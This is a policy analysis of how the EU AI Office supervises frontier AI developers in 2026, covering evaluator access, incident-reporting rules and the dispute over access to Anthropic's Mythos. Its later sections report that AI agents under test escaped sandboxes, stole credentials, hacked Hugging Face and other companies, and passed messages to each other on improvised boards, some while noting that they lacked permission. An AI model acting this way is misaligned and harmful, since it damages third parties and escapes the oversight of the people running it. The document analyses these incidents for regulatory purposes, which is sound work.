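A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, this means that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and creates no materially different risks. The reference model can be one that the company has fully assessed under the Code, or one that was already on the market when the Commission published the Code. An older model of this kind does not need to have been assessed under the Code, but the company must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

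The company can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones. A public call lasting 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks, and justify the lack of outside evaluators in the Model Report.

The quality of outside testing depends heavily on evaluators' access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for appropriate access without specifying what this means in practice. The paper proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators see only a model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. At the highest,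 they can examine its internals fully and retrain it. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability but also creates more opportunities for leaks.

Evaluators can also have too little time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that the testing organisation Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

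OpenAI's summary says only that the company "may" get input from outside experts, which is weaker than the Code's requirement. In practice, the company uses outside testers. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions a network of external experts who try to make the company's models misbehave, and collaborations with American and British government institutes.

Companies must attach any available reports by outside evaluators to the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. After release, they must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. The evaluators' work gives the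 Office some evidence that the company did not write, though proposals to embed evaluators inside companies would go much further.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their boards, executives and staff, and to describe the division in their safety frameworks. A company meets the requirement if, in a way suited to its risks, it assigns four roles:

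| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Someone who checks for the board that the arrangements are adequate, such as the head of internal audit |

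These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies must also promote a healthy "risk culture". Possible signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

On 28 October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret these rules. It concentrates on the four roles, where clarification is most needed, and combines legal analysis with lessons from other safety-critical industries. Its checklist should make it easier for the Office to compare companies, although signatories had already been working with the rules for more than a year when the study was published.

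An Irish subsidiary of OpenAI is the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The public summary does not state whether this board could stop a release that executives in the United States wanted, and it refers readers to another OpenAI document for details of how the company decides on deployment. The Office can learn from an allocation of roles who is answerable for a decision, but not whether the chief risk officer has ever prevailed in a disagreement with the head of research.

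### Serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
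| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. To encourage openness, the Code specifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

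Unlike the Code, the Act's definition of a serious incident has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches, so the Code fits the risks of AI models better in this respect. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, so the Office might learn of one only later, in an updated Model Report or as background to a real incident. These definitions became important in 2026, when models being tested broke into outside systems.

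### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The Office gets much fuller versions of these documents than the public does.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | Redactions allowed in the Office's copy | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within 5 business days of approval | None | Summary, if needed |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Only those that national security laws require | Summary, if needed |
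| Serious-incident report | Within 2 to 15 days | Those that other EU law requires | None required |
| Detailed records of the model's architecture, tests, safeguards and key decisions | On request | None specified | None required |

A company has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and any details that would weaken its safeguards. A full account of how testers got past a model's filters, for example, would help others do the same.

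The exception for national security laws may matter most for nuclear weapons. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. If an American company tested a model with classified material, US law might prevent it from giving the results to European officials, which would leave the Office poorly informed about one of the gravest risks.

### Can the Office rely on this evidence?

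For most of these documents, the company sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and writes up the results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that this leaves the Office enforcing definitions it has little power over. The Code requires companies to justify some choices, such as their risk tiers, but the companies decide how much justification is enough. Many other choices are judgments about which risks to take, even though they look like technical matters.

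Martino Lena gives two examples from OpenAI's published account of its model GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it risks overstating what the model can do. OpenAI also found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. In a third example, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to embedding outside evaluators in the company. All these decisions may be defensible, but the Code did not oblige either company to present them as choices that others could dispute.

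The main reply is that the Office does not have to take companies at their word, because it can request their records under Article 91 and have its own experts test a model under Article 92. This is a good answer when the dispute is about facts. If a company reports that its model cannot write a working cyberattack, for example, the Commission's experts can try to make it write one. Formal requests also reduce the risk of false reporting, because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. A misleading Model Report, by contrast, raises the same legal doubt as a misleading statement in an informal dialogue.

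The reply is weaker on thresholds, because no test can establish how many well-defended systems a model must be able to break into before it belongs in OpenAI's top tier. The Commission could still decide that a threshold was too lenient to satisfy the Act, since following the Code does not conclusively establish compliance, but it would have no official threshold for comparison. It would also need experts who could debate the threshold with the company's experts. In their 2025 statement, the Code's lead drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

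Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list, maintained by the Office, of the points at which companies have to make such judgments. Companies would record what they decided at each point and why, but the Code would not dictate the decision. They would still write their own reasons, but the Office could compare them. If four companies counted refusals as a sign of ability and a fifth counted them as failures, the Office could see that the fifth company's lower scores did not mean its model was safer.

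## Claude Mythos in spring 2026: asking for access before the powers applied

Model providers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but until August 2026 the Commission depended on what companies agreed to tell it. The hardest test of that arrangement came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, and shared it with a group of mostly American organisations. It took the Commission five months to get an EU body access to a model of this kind.

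### The year of dialogue

The AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers throughout the year. According to the European Commission, these covered how companies assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Office wanted to improve those practices as well as check them. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice, so both sides could work from the same text. Providers also gave the Office information, and they already had to notify it of their most advanced models.

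The Office prefers to begin with dialogue because it can assess a company's compliance while answering the company's questions, which are often genuine because the Act's terms are loose. But until August 2026 the Office had no stronger measure to use if dialogue failed. A company that gave an answer with little substance risked little more than a worse relationship with its future supervisor.

The dialogues were also about how providers manage risk. They did not give anyone in Europe a right to use a model, which many Europeans wanted after hearing about Mythos.

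### Who received the model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme for sharing the model, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

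Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that participants could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws.

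European authorities were mostly left out. Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about the model, and heise online's *Anthropic* reported that only Germany's had been in contact with Anthropic, and that contact was limited to talks. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had tested the model and published initial results. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said that British banks would get access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

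Banks in the euro area had no such promise. A senior official at Germany's central bank argued that these banks needed the model to protect themselves (Reuters, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states also pressed for access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

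How much Europe lost by waiting is debatable. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lyon is safer as soon as it installs the update. But the American partners had no reason to search software that a European bank or ministry had written for itself. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), worried especially about banks, because they are closely connected and still rely on ageing software.

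Hans de Vries of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was calmer. At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, he pointed out that companies were already fixing their software with less capable models that anyone could buy. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that he expected a painful few years but no "doomsday".

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission confirmed on 17 April that it was talking to Anthropic. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, which required it to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Reuters, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026). That duty did not entitle the Commission to try the model. It is disputed whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released in the EU, but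 this made little practical difference in April because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for any model.

By 11 May the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times without result. That day the Commission welcomed an offer from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to give it access to a new model with strong hacking abilities. The offer made Anthropic look uncooperative, and Regnier said a similar outcome would be ideal. But according to The Decoder, Regnier did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos.

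The Commission also had not settled who would use OpenAI's model. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) mentions three candidates: ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department, to which the Office belongs. The choice matters because these bodies have different jobs. ENISA helps European organisations defend themselves, so it would want to use the model to find flaws in their software. The AI Office supervises the developer, so it would want to know whether the company had tested the model properly and whether its safeguards worked. In the public argument over Mythos, "access" could refer to access for either purpose.

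Officials repeatedly cited the date when their powers would start. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the hearing on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, but that the company would come under the Office's jurisdiction on 2 August. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said that once the powers applied, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

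At a sitting of the full Parliament on 19 May, members from several groups wanted a new strategy against AI-powered attacks, and Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wanted the EU to obtain Mythos "at any cost". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that existing laws provided the necessary framework and tools but that the EU had to implement them fully, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

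Virkkunen was more specific in a written answer in June to Piotr Müller, a Polish member. She wrote that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", as quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She thus in effect acknowledged that both were voluntary until then.

Even the August powers would not have met the banks' demand. They let the Commission examine a model to supervise its provider, but they give banks, national cybersecurity agencies and ENISA no right to use the model for their own defence.

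### Why Anthropic held back

Anthropic's central reason was that people could use a model that finds flaws to exploit them as well as to repair them, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, the company predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. It also admitted that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and said that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either.

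Each additional user also increases the risk of the model ending up in the wrong hands. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and the Commission had done little in public to show that it could. When asked on 11 May how the Commission would protect such a model, Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas the British institute had a proven record.

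Anthropic may also not have been free to decide on access alone. At the end of April the White House opposed its plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied the shortage and said it was discussing further partners with the government.

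These are good reasons for keeping the group small, but they explain less well the order in which members joined. The British institute's record as a tester justified giving it the model, but British banks had no comparable record, and a single EU agency would have added little to the risk of a leak. American opposition explains more of the delay from late April onwards, though not why the first group included so few Europeans.

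### The offer to ENISA and the American order

Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May to press for access. The following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer but said the two sides were still working out the conditions.

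Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that one condition was for the EU to first set up a secure way of using the model. Another condition concerned how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the *Financial Times*. It is reasonable for a government to worry about this, because a list of unrepaired flaws in European government software would be valuable to a spy. Anyone who uses Mythos to search for flaws has to show it the code, and by default Anthropic now keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

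On 2 June, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme. These included organisations in France and Germany, according to the Free Press Journal.

Anthropic had by now produced a successor, Mythos 5, for approved partners, and Fable 5, the same model with safeguards that made it fit for public release. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, and called the order a misunderstanding.

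The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. The next day the Commission said that the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

The powers of August 2026 let the Commission fine Anthropic for refusing access to a model, but, as the American order showed, the Commission cannot change US export law. If Washington and Brussels gave contradictory orders, Anthropic, an American company based in San Francisco, would have to disobey one of them.

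### What ENISA received

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from the model's release to selected partners. The access was for defensive use only and, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, did not extend to the newer Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

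The Commission had held its enforcement powers for more than five weeks by then. Those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, but in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. The result also looks like a negotiated deal, since ENISA got a tool for defending European systems on terms Anthropic had agreed to. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, but it supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit and can presumably pass on what it learns.

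While the talks over ENISA were still going on, the Commission was also trying to make access depend less on one-off negotiations. Its action plan of 7 July promises a "blueprint" to help European organisations obtain advanced models, and a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also plans an EU centre of expertise for evaluating models, which should be operating in 2027. Bertuzzi objected in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) that the plan consisted mostly of recommendations and still relied on negotiated access. The criticism seems fair on access, since a blueprint can make a European agency a more trustworthy applicant but cannot oblige a company to grant it access.

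Anthropic has widened access too. Since October, qualifying security teams have been able to apply for its most capable models at three levels of access. A European bank can now apply without the Commission's help, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Müller had asked Virkkunen whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to the answer, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office had just over 100 people a year after its launch in June 2024, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and more than 125 earlier in 2026, according to the European Commission.

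The total overstates how many people supervise model developers, because the Office also has units for robotics, health and innovation policy. The safety unit's staff of 40 is a better guide. If the Code's strictest chapter applies to between 5 and 15 providers, as its lead drafters assumed, that is roughly three to eight people per provider. A frontier developer may have hundreds of people working on a model that the unit has to assess.

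Outside estimates of what the Office needs are much higher. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Code's lead drafters wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Neither number is strictly comparable with the current 40, since lawyers in the Office's compliance unit also work on general-purpose models, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. According to LaCasse, Politico reported in April that some of the Office's own officials also considered it understaffed and too low in the Commission's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

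The Office had no access to Mythos in the spring, so more staff would not have enabled it to test the model. Sioli told Parliament that the Office had analysed the model and found significant capabilities, but that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and others had published or told the Office. Still, expertise may have mattered more than legal powers in gaining access, since the British institute had no power to compel Anthropic either and was among the first to test the model.

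## The 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems

In the spring of 2026, European officials worried about what people might do with a model that could find and exploit software flaws. By September they knew that such models had also broken into other organisations' systems during training or testing, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such cases.

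The models were running as agents, working through long tasks on their own with software tools. To find out how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack, developers often switch off the safeguards included in the version customers use and rely on a sandbox to contain the model. Supervisors want companies to run these tests, but a sandbox failure also does the most harm during them.

### RubyGems, May

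RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of code for the Ruby language. Its operator, Ruby Central, accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The public learned who was behind the attack only on 11 September, when independent security researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents. Constantin's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, the agents flooded the registry with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to online services.

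OpenAI gave a milder account. It confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. It said it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws, and in mid-September it was still investigating the researchers' report (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). It is not clear which model was involved or whether OpenAI has since released it. The disagreement affects whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because misusing a website to get online is much less serious than trying to steal credentials.

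### Hugging Face, July

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to a test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck escaped from the sandbox, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board and looked for solutions elsewhere. Some noted in their written reasoning that they were attacking an unrelated company, probably without permission, and some refused to take part.

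An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and played a smaller part. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents repeated one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took control of a customer's application running on the cloud service Modal. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. From 13 to 19 July, the agents targeted OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

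Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It published a notice on 16 July and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into the servers. The company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

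OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in July, the people leading the response did not know how significant those signs were. They repaired the affected software, which also wiped the message board, and let the tests resume. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

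OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI now knows what to look for. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters points out that spotting bad behaviour in one record afterwards is much easier than raising a useful alarm among millions of records as they come in.

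### Anthropic and Google

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Euronews' *Anthropic admits its AI models hacked three companies during testing* (2026) reported a similar admission by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Euronews described the model as Anthropic's most powerful, but that does not establish whether it was on sale in Europe. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) says these intrusions, like OpenAI's, happened during security evaluations.

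On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using information it found online and credentials it guessed. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model believed that these credentials were within the scope of the test. If so, the incident differs from the Hugging Face case, where some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their task and carried on. A clearer description of the test might have stopped Gemini but would have done little to stop agents that already suspected they were exceeding their task.

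In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, published on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed other cases, found by two outside testing partners, of its models going beyond the limits of their tests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also mentions incidents involving Meta's models. Carelessness at a single company is a poor explanation for incidents involving this many developers.

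### What the companies told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which does not give the date. The date matters because the Code of Practice sets deadlines for such reports, and five days after OpenAI made the connection would have been 25 July. By 1 August the Commission was discussing the incidents with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It is not clear whether Anthropic or Google filed a formal incident report.

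OpenAI did not file a formal report about the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office had not received one, though it knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv and Soares both write that the Act required a report. Euractiv's account does not make clear whether the Commission itself has concluded that OpenAI broke the law.

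Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, which also began in the spring. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts on it, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Two days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's statement is probably the better evidence, because he spoke on the record for the body that receives the reports.

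However, Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly. If OpenAI did not file the report until September, it would be hard to call the filing prompt, since the events took place in the spring.

If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, its decision not to report the RubyGems one looks odd. Nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused measurable harm, whereas RubyGems had to suspend new sign-ups for four days. The difference may have more to do with publicity than with the law. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face incident, its worst known, but not the RubyGems one.

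### Were these "serious incidents"?

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55 as requiring providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents. Whether providers had to report the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents depends on what kind of harm the agents caused and whether Article 55 covers the models behind them.

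The Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI *systems*, but that is unlikely to be much of an obstacle here, since an agent is a model plus the tools and software that let it act. The harm requirement is more difficult, because the harm can be indirect but must be of a kind listed in the definition. DLA Piper (2025) criticises that definition for leaving many of its terms vague or undefined.

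| Harm in the Act's definition | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely, since the company contained the intrusion | Unlikely, since registrations reopened after four days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Possible, if the private data identified people | Possible only if the agents obtained personal data |
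| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, with dozens of servers compromised | Weak, unless the clean-up was very costly |

In the Hugging Face case, the strongest argument is probably about fundamental rights. EU data protection law exists to protect a fundamental right, and private data or credentials taken from a company's servers may well identify its users or staff. The property argument depends on whether a compromised server counts as damaged when its owner can rebuild it. The same questions would decide the Anthropic and Google cases, where much less is known about what the models did once inside.

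The RubyGems incident is harder to bring under the Act. If OpenAI's account is right, the harm was a few days' inconvenience and some cleanup. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt to steal keys counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

The Hugging Face intrusion surely counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, and the RubyGems incident might count too if the researchers' account holds up. If only the voluntary Code required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, the missing report would damage its claim to follow the Code but would not necessarily be an offence.

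The wiki incident fits neither text well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that the Code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and that thousands of agents chatting on an abandoned website are not obviously either. A supervisor should still want to hear about it, because OpenAI's agents were using improvised message boards in May, and in July a message board helped them break into Hugging Face. A definition based on harm will tend to exclude such warnings.

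The reporting duty may also depend on which model was involved. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the duty, because the Act excludes pre-market testing and Article 55 covers models already on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) contends instead that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. Herbosch is a member of the Commission's Scientific Panel.

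Küsters overlooks the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for smaller technology companies, points out that this model was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider had to report serious incidents. That makes it difficult to treat the whole affair as research on an unreleased model, although OpenAI could argue that the released model's share of the damage was too small to be serious on its own. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the incident. Whether the EU has a right to be told about the next incident of this kind therefore depends on whether the Act covers models that are never released.

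Timing is also a problem because the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents both happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the duty to report has applied since August 2025. OpenAI might argue that the Commission cannot punish it for failing to report in May. The Commission might answer that a report still missing in September is a continuing breach.

### How Brussels responded

Senior Commission officials commented on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. They said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI's August report later showed that the company had such tools but had left them off during the tests involved.

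In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss it. But when asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

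This claim is reasonable for released models but much less convincing for the internal model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers that model. Even if it does, the Commission's strongest measures are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and OpenAI had never put this one on the market. Banning its sale in Europe would not have changed how OpenAI ran its tests.

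Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers market restrictions among the Act's strongest tools, but warns that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and moved to another. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its internal model after the incident. Pandit wants regulators to check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code and to specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company solves its safety problems.

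That would address the failure much more directly than a sales ban. But the Commission would first have to evaluate the model, which takes time, and the agents needed only a few days to get from their first stolen credentials to control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. Such safeguards will come too late unless the Commission and the companies agree on them in advance.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks the means to use them. He wants the Commission to give it political backing, resources and technical expertise, and calls for clearer rules and for fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies. Benifei's and Pandit's remedies address different parts of the problem. More experts would help the Office judge whether a sandbox was good enough, but would not settle whether the law allows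 it to inspect a sandbox that holds an unreleased model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says there is no clear consensus on that question.

The Scientific Panel discussed the incidents, the monitoring of models, and AI that improves itself at its special meeting on 9 October. The incidents are closely connected to monitoring because monitors like OpenAI's work only while a model's written reasoning remains readable and reflects what the model is doing. The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair, and the members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's chapter on safety and security.

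Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, opened the meeting and told the panel that the first formal requests for information had gone to the providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered, among other things, the environments in which models run (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the same day that she had urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. This advice does not fully address the incidents, because the models did the damage during safety tests.

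The Commission's page on the panel lists the subjects of the meeting but gives no conclusions. If the members thought a particular model posed a concrete risk, they could vote to send the AI Office a qualified alert. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was assessing replies from the two companies, and that formal investigations could open that month.

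### What only the companies could reveal

Outsiders found some of the evidence. Hugging Face detected an intruder, Ruby Central saw a flood of suspicious packages, and independent researchers later traced the activity on RubyGems and the German wiki to OpenAI. Such investigations are valuable but slow. In both cases the researchers published in September, about four months after the events began.

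Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered OpenAI's incidents, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. In September, OpenAI announced a framework for faster reporting of misbehaviour by its models. The framework may well reveal more cases, but OpenAI can change it because the company sets its own reporting rules.

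An outsider could not have reconstructed what happened inside OpenAI. The Commission knows from OpenAI's own published account that an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face, that staff had seen warning signs in May and that the monitors were off. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report, but they did so by arrangement with OpenAI. The law may have required OpenAI to notify the AI Office, but it did not require a detailed public account of the company's mistakes.

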